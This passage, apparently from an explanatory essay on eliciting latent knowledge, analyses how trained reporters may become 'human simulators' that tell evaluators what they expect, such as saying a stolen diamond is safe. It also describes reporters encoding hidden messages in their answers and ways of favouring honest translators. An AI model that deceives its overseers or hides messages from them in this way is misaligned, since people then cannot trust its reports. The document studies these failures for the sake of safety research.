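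- direct translator: 20 + λT
- human simulator: 0 + λS

Training selects the translator only if λ(S − T) is greater than 20. With perfect labels, any advantage in simplicity would be enough. With 20 predictable mistakes, the translator has to be much simpler, and if it is the larger of the two, it scores worse on both simplicity and agreement with the labels. More data of the same quality makes this worse. With 2,000 scenarios and the same error rate, the translator loses 40 marks, while its advantage in simplicity stays the same.

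Christiano and colleagues roughly estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate in the labels would have to be well below one in 10,000. The evaluators in the vault example make mistakes at 200 times that rate. Even so, Christiano and colleagues focus less on wrong labels than on simplicity. They see several promising ways to reduce errors or make training less sensitive to them. They add that a method which favoured honesty when the labels were perfect would probably survive a few mistakes, whereas perfect labels alone might still produce a simulator.

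They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described essentially the same problem earlier and seemed to them more concerned about the data. He worried that the best possible prediction of a person's labels must always take the person into account. If evaluators could make almost no mistakes, it would be right to work on simplicity first. That seems achievable for questions about a diamond on a pedestal, but much less so for questions such as whether a plan for making AI safe would work.

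The kind of mistake also affects which simulator training finds. The reflection would fool even a perfect reasoner who had only the video and didn't know the lamp's effect, so the idealised person in the formula makes that mistake too. Suppose that only 12 of the 20 mistakes come from the reflection, and the other 8 come from evaluators misjudging the odds in a way people often do. The translator scores 980. The idealised simulator reasons correctly about the odds and scores 992. Only a simulator that also reproduces these evaluators' reasoning errors scores 1,000. Careless labelling therefore rewards something close to predicting the evaluators themselves.

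### Motive and method

It is harder to see why a reporter would predict its evaluators' beliefs if the labels are accurate. When people always label the vault correctly, a reporter can get full marks by working out where the diamond is, and predicting where people think it is would only add a step. Such a reporter might reason from the video much as people do, without representing them or their opinion of its answers. It would say "yes" when shown the screen because its own reasoning led to that answer.

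On this view, the vault problem has little to do with what the reporter wants. A reporter that reasons for itself fails on hard questions because it never learned how to answer them. It was trained only on questions that people could answer, so it could pass with abilities no greater than theirs. The predictor learns from what the camera goes on to show, which can teach it things that nobody could have labelled. The developers hope the reporter will draw on the predictor, and for that they need to give the reporter the right structure, because the right objective would not be enough. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, likewise describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

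This account fits some human simulators, but not every reporter that gives the expected answer. Christiano and colleagues describe one that does look inside the predictor. In their example, a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The reporter was trained to use as little computation as possible, so it stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Once the robber controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter says "yes" before working out whether the theft will happen. It has access to the predictor's knowledge and may be able to translate it. It gives a false answer because the shortcut worked well in training, which doesn't require it to want anything.

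The argument about structure does not remove the objection about motive either. Suppose developers built a system with a perfect translator inside it. If the system wanted approval, it could use the translator to find out that the diamond was gone and still say "yes". It would be a better deceiver than before, since it would know exactly when it was deceiving. Answering one objection therefore does not answer the other. The first is that the system may not care whether its answers are true, and the second is that its way of producing answers may not draw on what it knows.

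A test for reward-seeking, such as the one Højmark and colleagues use, can miss a faulty method. A reporter that draws its own conclusions from the video isn't seeking reward, so it would rightly pass the test, but it would still wrongly say that the diamond was safe.

Whether such a reporter is honest depends on what counts as the system. The reporter's answer matches its own conclusion. But Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the system's model of the world, and if the system includes the predictor, that model makes "no" far more probable. Similarly, a witness may recognise a man's face at once but be unable to tell the police the shape of his nose. The witness has the information in some form, since he uses it to pick the man out of a crowd, but he can't use it to describe the face. If he guesses, his description may be sincere and wrong, and a stronger desire to help the police won't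 enable him to describe the nose.

Giving an oracle the goal of answering correctly would therefore not be enough. If it had learned to answer questions about the vault by reasoning from the video, it would report that the diamond was safe even while trying to answer correctly. The goal would still be worth having, because if the system found out that its method could fail, it would have a reason to look for a better one, perhaps by learning to consult its own predictions. A system that wanted approval would have no such reason as long as its evaluators were satisfied. But the system that wanted to answer correctly would first have to discover the failure, and when the screen is convincing enough, the video contains no sign of it.

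## Can correct feedback on answers guarantee an honest system?

Wrong labels favour a system that predicts its evaluators over an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that even if developers never gave a wrong label, they could not be certain of getting an honest system. If an evaluator marks every training answer correctly but would make mistakes on other questions, a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts earns the same marks as an honest one. In the same paper, they prove that rewarding true answers gives a system a reason to be honest. The two results are compatible, but explaining why requires some definitions.

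### The weather reporter as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues state their results using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, as rain influences how wet the ground is. Chance variables get their values from the world, decision variables from the system's choices, and a utility variable records the reward.

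In the example of a system that reports the weather, the chance variables are temperature, rainfall, wind, sunshine and the question somebody asks, and the decision is the answer. Arrows run into the answer from the question, temperature, rainfall and wind, because the system has these when it answers. No arrow runs from sunshine to the answer, because nobody measured it.

Arrows also run from the question, the answer and the measurements to the reward. If the question is about temperature, the reward is 1 when the answer matches the measurement and 0 when it doesn't. The measurements are observable, but sunshine is latent (hidden from the developers), so no arrow can run directly from sunshine to the reward.

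The diagram also lets us define a change of situation precisely. If the developers moved the weather station to a desert, the process that determines rainfall would change, but the other arrows could stay the same. A policy is a rule for answering in one situation, and an agent supplies a policy for every situation. An agent is robustly capable in a set of situations if its policy for each one earns the highest possible expected reward there.

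A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on observable variables, a way of collecting examples from situations the developers can set up, and an algorithm that trains an agent. To solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the strategy must produce a capable agent that answers every question honestly, including questions about the sunshine.

### Two honest referees

Friedl and colleagues define honesty using two diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent believes it to be. The first determines whether an answer is truthful, and the second whether it is honest. The definition assumes that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about its own measurements. Sharing variables removes the problem of translating between different pictures of the world, which was a large part of the difficulty with the diamond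 in the vault. Even though this makes the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, they still can't be certain of success.

The referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate sometimes makes an honest mistake because he lacks information. Friedl and colleagues add a second referee, whose linesmen are always right, but he ignores them because he thinks they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a scorer was onside, he disallows the goal. He is also honest, since he believes they were bribed, but he had all the information he needed and made the mistake because his beliefs about the world were false.

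Honest answers are therefore sure to be true only if the agent has enough information and an accurate enough picture. It has enough information if its observations leave only one possible value for the thing in question. For accuracy, Friedl and colleagues use a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote the impossibility paper. The theorem concerns an agent's regret, which is the expected reward it loses by not following the best possible policy. If the agent's regret is at most δ across a very wide range of situations, its probabilities can't be far from the real ones, and for small δ the possible error grows in proportion to δ.

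Suppose the observations establish that a player was onside. The real probability of "onside" is then 1, and the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where δ is the agent's regret and C is a constant that depends on the diagram. Once Cδ falls below one half, the agent considers "onside" the most probable value, so the honest answer must be true. If C were 10, a regret below 0.05 would be enough. But C grows with the number of variables, so an agent that answers questions about a whole city might need a far smaller regret than one that judges offsides.

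### Why rewarding true answers rewards honest ones

Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them. Rewarding the truth has the same effect on what it pays the agent to say. Suppose an infallible video referee checks every call after the match, and the referee on the pitch earns one point for each correct call. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that the player was offside, calling offside earns him 0.7 of a point on average, and allowing play to continue earns 0.3. In general, as the agent sees it,

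expected reward for answering y = Pr(Y = y | observations).

The agent expects the most reward from the answer it thinks most probable, which is by definition the honest answer. Even the suspicious referee, who will lose many points, expects to earn the most on each call by making the one he believes is correct.

Mistakes by the evaluator change this only if the agent can predict them. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose bridge inspectors check a type of weld that the agent can recognise. If they misjudge 40% of these welds, their mistakes are not learnable, but if they misjudge 60%, their mistakes are learnable.

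Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so its best policy is to give the verdict it expects, even when that verdict is false. A sufficiently capable agent also has an accurate picture of the world, so it gives the false answer while believing something else. This conclusion is stronger than that of the impossibility theorem because it covers every capable agent, not just a possible one. But developers can avoid this outcome by eliminating the learnable mistakes.

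Even perfectly correct feedback gives an AI a reason to be honest only while that feedback affects its reward. Friedl and colleagues compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them, so the bids reveal their private valuations. This works because the winner actually receives the object. A deployed chatbot may receive no reward for an honest answer, so its developers need the honesty they rewarded in training to continue without one.

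### The theorem and its proof

The paper's example is an agent that learns to judge computer code. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the labels are right. Later, the agent is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest agent that detects the fault answers "faulty", while an agent that has learned to predict the engineer answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human.

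The impossibility theorem has four conditions:

- In training, the agent is right by the developers' standard when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and it earns 1 for this and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any training situation.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations. This means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

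If all four hold, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two possible goals. Let D be the agent's answer, Y the matter in question and E the evaluator's verdict.

1. Under the truth goal, the agent earns 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given its observations, and 0 otherwise. Under the verdict goal, it earns 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.
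2. In every training situation, the evaluator's most probable verdict is the same as the most probable truth. A policy that is best for either goal is therefore best for both.
3. Now take an agent with an accurate picture of the world that pursues the verdict goal as well as possible in every situation. By step 2, it also does as well as possible on the truth goal throughout training, so it counts as robustly capable there.
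4. The strategy might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, so it might produce this one.
5. Outside training, there is a situation in which the most probable verdict is false. The agent gives that verdict, although its own picture of the world makes another answer more probable. It is therefore dishonest.

In the code example, the honest agent and the simulator could both score 10,000 out of 10,000 in training. Their answers would first differ on the subtle fault, which no engineer had labelled.

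Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on anything specific to honesty. Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general lemma: an indifferent strategy can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever a right and a wrong goal call for the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The proof assumes little about what a goal is, because an agent in their sense is only a rule that supplies policies. It covers both a system that wants the engineer's approval and one that has simply learned to reason as the engineer does.

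*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a finite number of tests may fail to identify how a system behaves elsewhere if the system can pick up signs of whether it is being evaluated. The paper assumes that the possible systems include some that agree on all the tests but disagree on other cases. As with indifference, the conclusion depends mostly on this assumption.

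### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that an indifferent strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how often. It applies equally to a method that produces one simulator in a million attempts and to one that produces nine in ten. Bridge designers accept a small chance of failure, which they can estimate from tests of steel and concrete. But ordinary tests don't help estimate the chance that an agent is a simulator, as long as they use questions the evaluator judges correctly.

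Suppose developers initially think an honest agent is three times as likely as a simulator. Both would pass every test of this kind, so by Bayes' rule a pass doesn't change the odds between them. After a million passes, the developers will have ruled out only incompetent agents, and the odds will still be three to one.

Indifference is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Friedl and colleagues' abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also requires indifference, which is a separate condition. An algorithm given only answers could still reliably favour the simpler of two networks, and the honest one might be simpler. The theorem doesn't establish which is simpler, because it assumes there is no mismatch between the system's concepts and people's, and that mismatch is what made the direct translator look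 complicated.

Because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, an algorithm that always produced an honest agent would still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to believe it did so. The developers would then have an honest system but no grounds for trusting it. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, they need some reason to think that their training favours honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to influence which kind of agent results by training a model under several standards of oversight and then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The theorem also does not rule out methods that inspect a network's internal computation, because two agents that give identical answers in training may compute them differently.

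Developers might instead extend correct marking to the cases that would fool their evaluators. For example, they could plant subtle faults in code and use their knowledge of where the faults are to mark the agent's answers. An agent that simulated an ordinary engineer would then lose marks. But the evaluator would now be an engineer who knows about the planted faults, and an agent could learn to simulate that evaluator too. It would call code faulty only when it seemed likely that someone had planted a fault the developers would recognise. Planting faults still helps, because it increases the number of cases in which an agent that predicts the verdict gives the true answer. But the theorem still applies as long as there is any case the evaluator would get wrong.

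### Idealised agents and trained networks

A robustly capable agent is by definition perfect in the situations it covers, and no trained network is perfect. The positive result requires only a nearly perfect agent, but that agent must do well in far more situations than training includes. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes an agent that copes with local changes to any variable in its environment, and with random mixtures of such changes. An oracle that answers questions about bridges, for example, might have to cope with a different grade of steel, heavier traffic and faulty gauges, in every combination. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would still learn part of the true picture.

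Their theorem has two other limits that matter for an oracle. It covers only tasks in which the agent's answer doesn't change the thing the question is about. If a roads authority asks whether a bridge will collapse this year and closes it on hearing "yes", the answer affects what happens. The theorem also guarantees an accurate picture only of variables that influence the reward. Sunshine is included if it affects the temperature, because the developers reward correct answers about temperature. If a hidden crack never affected anything the inspectors saw or marked, the theorem would give no reason to expect that the oracle had learned about it, let alone that it was concealing it.

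Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result about agents that are less than perfect. Their agents pursue goals made up of up to n steps, in an environment they can fully observe, and the chance that an agent reaches its goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. One can then work out from the agent's behaviour how probable it takes each event to be. If an event's real probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

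√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent is at least 90% as successful as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the recovered picture could leave the event out altogether. A very capable agent can therefore know little about rare events, such as the failure of a girder that looks sound, and these are the events people would most want to ask an oracle about. Richens and colleagues also prove that there is no such guarantee for agents whose goals extend only to the immediate result of their next action. An oracle that gives one answer and receives one mark is more like these agents than like a planner, so any argument that its picture is accurate has to rest on the variety of situations it can handle.

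Experiments give another reason for caution. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them well, including in systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see how it would extend them. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the law that fitted its predictions changed from one sample of data to another. It seemed to have learned separate rules that each worked for a particular task.

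The network was trained only on orbits, so the experiment is weak evidence about language models trained on large amounts of text. But if an oracle's knowledge of bridges were of this kind, the formal definition of honesty would be hard to apply, because one set of rules inside the oracle might imply that a girder was cracked while another implied it was sound. The oracle would then have no single picture of the world that determined which answer was honest.

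These gaps between theory and practice weaken the positive result more than the impossibility result. The argument from true answers to honest and correct ones depends on accurate beliefs. The impossibility proof formally assumes perfect agents, but its central idea requires only two systems that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere, which imperfect networks can easily do.

Even if we know an agent's goal, its past behaviour may not be enough to predict its future choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for patients to do well. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the AI has learned exactly how patients fare under each treatment. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good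 level. The paper gives two causal models of what affects the outcome, both of which fit everything the AI has seen. In one, treatment A helps one in five of the new patients and treatment B helps four in five. In the other, A helps four in five and B two in five. Observers can't tell from the AI's behaviour which model it uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

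An oracle with the right goal could therefore still surprise its developers. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour sometimes rules out particular choices in a new situation. This is more likely if its conditions were common in training. A similar approach might show that an oracle would never give certain dangerous answers, even if it couldn't show that the oracle was honest.

Experiments on language models suggest that real training has biases, but that these don't reliably favour truth. For one test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a Llama 3.1 model's internal activity as it processed correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the classifier to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from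 incorrect ones. To make this harder, they added a remark to each prompt saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

This classifier and the other methods they tested did worse on problems with such distracting features. The statements about numbers contained no such character, so correct labels could not teach the classifier to ignore one. When Canavan and colleagues gave the methods political statements to sort by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that was the more prominent feature in the model. Training a classifier attached to a 2024 model is much simpler than a full training run, but the result suggests that developers who rely on correct labels also rely on truth being the most prominent feature that fits those labels.

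## Can training make honesty easier to learn than predicting the evaluator?

When two systems score equally well, training tends to produce the one that is easier to learn. Developers who can't tell a direct translator from a human simulator by their scores can therefore try to change which is easier to learn. They might add penalties that fall more heavily on the simulator, or improve the evaluators until predicting their judgments requires knowing the truth. Researchers have developed several versions of both ideas, mostly in theory, and have found cases in which almost all of them would fail.

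### A translation that pays for itself

In 2021 Christiano proposed a three-step training method. His example is a model that watches recent video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who watch the later video supply the training answers.

The first step deals with the simulator's advantage in simplicity. Christiano measures simplicity by the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify something. In his illustration, the model of the world takes a trillion bits. Translating its contents into language takes another 10,000, but predicting what a person would say takes only another 1,000, because the world model already includes people and the simulator just has to find their answers in it. If training selects for the smaller total, it produces the simulator.

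Christiano's idea is that the direct translator pays for language twice. It specifies what words mean, and its world model also contains people who know what words mean. If training fixed the meanings first, it could use them to work out part of the description of people, which would make that description cheaper. The algorithm runs roughly as follows:

1. Give the network one model of the world and two "heads", which are small final parts that turn the contents of the world model into answers. The honest head translates. The imitating head looks up what a person would say.
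2. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
3. Choose the other half of the world model at random. If the two heads disagree on the training questions, throw this half away and choose again until they agree.
4. Keep the combination most likely to have produced the training answers.

Throwing choices away saves bits. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, but if a rule eliminates seven of them, there is nothing left to pick, and the rule has saved all three. In general, a rule that only a fraction f of the options satisfy saves log₂(1/f) bits. Most randomly chosen descriptions of people would have them talking nonsense, so their answers would not match the honest head's. If one description in 2^10,000 has people using words correctly, agreement saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

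(N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The simulator alone takes the same total number of bits. Agreement has saved as many bits as the honest head added, so the honest head has no advantage yet. Christiano doubts that this step could give it one, because agreement can save at most the bits needed to specify the honest head. Drawing world models at random until one passed would be infeasible, so he also sketches how ordinary training might approximate the search.

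The second step breaks the tie by labelling the data in two ways. For the simple labels, a person on the scene says what is happening. For the complex labels, people study camera footage, compare many witnesses' answers and get help from AIs. The two heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple labels are right. The main head, which will answer users' questions, must also match the labels in a larger dataset that includes cases where the complex process found a mistake in the simple labels.

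Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to imitate the simple labels and 2,000 to imitate the complex ones. The main possibilities are then:

| Main head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Imitates complex labels | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Imitates complex labels | Imitates complex labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
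| Imitates complex labels | Imitates simple labels | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Imitates simple labels | Any | – | – | Fails on the larger dataset |

The combination that fits the data and takes the fewest bits to specify has an honest main head. This result depends on the complex labels being harder to imitate than the simple ones. Christiano hopes they would be, because the AIs that help with the labelling could be as large as the model in training, which could not easily simulate them. The result also depends on the two kinds of labels agreeing so often that their agreement saves few bits. He calls the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

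The third step is meant to keep wrong labels from undoing the other two, since even a few mistakes that the model can predict would favour the simulator in a large enough dataset. Christiano would show people pairs of answers and penalise an answer only when they are confident it is the worse one. In his example, people counting the chairs in a room miss one that is out of sight, and miss it again when they study the video. Their mistake does no harm if the model hasn't detected the chair either, but it does if the model reports the chair and is penalised for it. If the model can explain how people missed the chair in a way they find plausible, they can decline to choose between the answers.

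A dishonest model could invent explanations of this kind. Christiano replies that the procedure would not reward it for doing so, and that if the first two steps worked, simplicity would favour the honest model. But caution about penalties means that the model gets the least training on questions where people are unsure, so its answers there depend on how it generalises from other questions.

### What else the agreement check can buy

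In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, looked for flaws in its first step. He treats the problem as a contest in which a defender proposes a method of preferring simple systems, and an attacker looks for a dishonest system that the method would favor over the honest one.

Hubinger first asks whether the simulator is actually simpler than an honest head. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and an honest head might reuse it without adding complexity. But if the world model describes people neuron by neuron, it would be hard to extract the meanings of words from it. If it describes how people reason, including their mistakes, a head that copied the description would copy the mistakes too. He concludes that the problem may be real and goes on to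 Christiano's solution.

The weakness he finds is that the method discards any world model that fails the check without penalty, whatever the check tests. A dishonest system need not use the check to compare an honest head with an imitating one. It could instead check whether the second half of each training video follows from the first. Only an accurate world model would pass, so the system would get most of its trillion bits with almost no penalty.

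An honest system could use the same trick and also compare the two heads. But a world model that predicts the videos probably has to represent how the people in them use words. Agreement between the heads would then rule out very little more, so nothing would offset the honest head's 10,000 bits. Hubinger thinks this attack is probably the most damaging to the original proposal.

He would block it by requiring the two heads to agree on every possible input, not just on the training data. A system could then benefit from predicting videos only if its check could tell realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, which might take about as many bits as the world model itself.

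But the heads shouldn't agree on every input, because developers want the honest head to answer differently when something has fooled people. The check should therefore apply only where a person ought to understand the situation, and that depends on the description of people that training is still choosing. If training chooses a description of a person who understands nothing, the check never applies and the description passes. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. Such a person takes few bits to describe, so passing the check is easy and saves almost no bits.

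Training might also produce a description of people whose behaviour keeps the world simple. Nobody in the training videos has lived for a million years, and describing what such a person would do could take many bits. Training can save those bits by producing a description in which people would never choose to live that long, even if real people would.

Hubinger proposes partial remedies for several of these problems. For the problem of people who keep the world simple, he develops Christiano's suggestion that the check treat the honest head's answers as fixed, so that a simpler world no longer makes agreement easier. He calculates that this favors the intended system by a factor of two, which may not be enough. For the "rocks for brains" problem, he suggests running the check on questions about "basic" facts, chosen without consulting the description of people. He doesn't expect such questions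 to be hard to specify. The method must also specify which parts of the world model to choose at which stage, and this could use up the bits it saves. A network that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid this.

The calculations also assume that training has a budget of bits, but ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time. Christiano uses the distance they move from their starting values as a stand-in for complexity, which is only a rough model of what makes one solution easier to reach than another. The proposal is best read as showing that honesty's disadvantage in simplicity can change. Christiano thought the details were unlikely to hold up.

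### Rewards and penalties for the reporter

The report on the diamond in the vault led to a larger search for ways to favour the direct translator. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy had to handle every counterexample the centre had described so far, so a winner could still fail in a case nobody had described. When the centre announced the results, it gave counterexamples to the winning strategies.

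Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers are hard to predict, or when they are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The reward is meant to favor a direct translator, whose answers vary more than a human simulator's because they can differ between two worlds that look alike on camera.

A reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. Like a human simulator, it works out how probable each course of events is given the video. It then picks one according to those probabilities, using the predictor's internal state as the random seed, the number that determines the result of a simulated random choice. Suppose 1,000 videos show the diamond in place, people would give each a 5% chance of hiding a theft, and 50 of them do. A human simulator answers "safe" every time. The randomising reporter answers "stolen" about 50 times, but on average only two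 or three of those answers are about videos that hide a theft. High marks in training don't rule this reporter out, because when people can settle a question from the video, only one answer is probable and the reporter picks it.

A more popular proposal was to reward the reporter for useful answers. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would get more reward when the second AI did well. If the second AI has limited computing power, it may not be able to make much use of random answers.

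The reporter and the second AI could develop a code in which "the diamond is there" conveys one thing and "it is on its pedestal" conveys another. Developers can prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. But wherever people don't know the answer, the reporter can still choose its answer to carry a message. The centre's example is a question about the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such questions, but the code could also use the question of whether a robber has tampered with the camera, which people can't answer from the video. It isn't clear that a reporter could run such a code efficiently. The centre gave prizes to the better versions of this proposal because defeating them required the further pessimistic assumption that it could.

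Developers could also penalise a reporter for giving very different answers about very similar situations. Suppose there are ten attempts to steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a false picture of it. The screen takes a second to go up at first, then half a second, then a quarter, and by the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator says every time that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator says so nine times and then abruptly says that the diamond is still there.

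This requires a measure of similarity, and the obvious one is how close the predictor's internal states are. That measure fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list, but the list can then describe an empty pedestal instead of a diamond in the vault. With such a predictor, an honest reporter's answers could change more abruptly than a simulator's.

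Developers might also start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it. They would then enlarge the predictor in small steps, each time preferring the reporter that differs least from the last one. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because keeping it honest takes only small changes.

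The counterexample is a predictor that learns a new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might first track individual cells and later track whole moving objects. Even if the predictor relies only slightly on the new method at first, the translator immediately needs a second dictionary. If simulating people is easier to learn than a new dictionary, training may add a simulator for the new method and keep the translator for the old one. The reporter would then be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor stored the relevant fact.

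These counterexamples mostly depend on a simulator being much simpler or faster than a translator. They are good reasons not to rely on any of the strategies as a guarantee, but they don't show that the strategies would fail on the language models people actually train. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 explains why researchers look for such strategies, since correct marks alone can't rule out an evaluation simulator if training favors neither it nor a translator. Christiano and colleagues had hoped, by the end of 2022, to make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem is hard.

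### Debate and better evaluators

If an evaluator were right about every question, predicting the evaluator would be the same as telling the truth. Developers could therefore leave the reporter's incentives as they are and try to improve the evaluator.

One way is to use a judge who has inside information. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion loses marks, because the operator's label is correct.

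But a reporter could match the operator's labels by checking for all one hundred weaknesses, as a tireless person would, while still using only ideas that people have. If the AI that runs the vault exploited a fact about transistors that nobody knows, this reporter would report that the diamond was safe.

Debate is one way AIs could help fill such gaps in people's knowledge. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In the bridge example, one AI might say that the bridge will hold, and the other might point to a gauge whose readings have risen steadily for months. The inspectors would not have found that gauge among thousands, but they may be able to check the claim once they know where to look.

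A debate of this kind could get a true answer from an oracle that wants only approval. Such an oracle says "no" about the cracked bridge when q, the probability that the inspectors discover the crack before they mark the answer, is above one half. Suppose that q is 0.1 without a debate, and that an opponent who gains by exposing the crack raises it to 0.7. The expected mark then falls from 0.9 to 0.3 for "yes" and rises from 0.1 to 0.7 for "no". The oracle now tells the truth because it expects to lose if it lies.

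This works only if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. If the oracle can persuade the inspectors to dismiss the gauge readings, q stays low however long the two AIs argue. Debate and related methods try to prevent this by breaking a hard judgement into pieces small enough for a person to check directly. An inspector may not be able to judge a whole argument about metal fatigue, but can check whether a particular reading rose in March.

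Christiano and colleagues accept that these methods face many problems, but they assume for the sake of argument that all of them can be solved, so that the assisting AIs do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find. They still don't think that debate would solve the problem of the vault, because they doubt that people and their assistants could learn everything the predictor knows.

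Their reason is that training a network and doing science are different ways of gaining knowledge, and either could be more efficient for a given subject. Training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than training one only to predict the fold. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the resources needed to build the AI. With a limited budget, the assistants might never discover some of what the predictor has learned. The judge and both debaters would then miss a theft that depended on that knowledge, and a reporter that simulated the judge would answer that the diamond was safe.

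The Alignment Research Center leaves open the possibility that such a strong judge would be right about everything, or would be too complicated for a reporter to simulate. Either would remove the counterexample, but the centre would need a new argument to show that either is true. The objection is also weaker for more ordinary uses. Getting the truth about a crack from an oracle through debate depends on whether somebody can explain the evidence to an inspector. That may be possible even if the predictor also knows many things that nobody could explain.

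Some entrants hoped to go beyond the best available judge by extrapolation. Developers would train a model to give the answers of evaluators numbered from 1 to 10, each more careful than the last, and then ask it for the answer of evaluator 1,000. But training includes no labels from evaluator 1,000, so a model that has learned to predict how labels are produced might treat the number as a clerical error and give the answer of whoever probably made that error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on a similar extrapolation to an ideal evaluator.

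Christiano and colleagues consider a more radical way to improve the judge. A computer would search for the changes to people's picture of the world that best predicted the videos, and people would adopt them. This could give them knowledge that ordinary science would not have reached in time. But the picture that best predicts the videos might not include diamonds or robbers, and then people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer their original question.

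### What counts as the real answer

If a system doesn't think in terms of diamonds, it is unclear what its real answer to a question about a diamond would be, which is an objection to the whole project. When Christiano published his three-step proposal, a commenter objected that it offered no way to tell real answers from fake ones, and that any "real" answer was in the end a human one, because people set up the question and judge the result.

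Christiano agreed that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but replied that it clearly differs from saying what a person would say, since everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or deceived. In his example, a model answers that no one entered a data centre, although it has represented someone getting in and altering the surveillance logs to hide the visit. We don't need a theory of truth to call that answer wrong. The commenter then described a case where "no one entered" is a reasonable answer because the only visitor had permission to be there. The question is ambiguous in that case, and asking whether anyone at all went in would remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity doesn't justify the same answer when the model has represented a burglar.

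In a later post, Christiano described more exactly what a real answer would be when a person and an AI have different models of the world. Let s′ be a course of events in the AI's terms, P′ the probabilities it gives to such courses, and O′(s′) what people would observe if s′ happened. Let c be the correspondence that turns the AI's description of events into a human one. Then the intended answer to a question q, after observations ω, is

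IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

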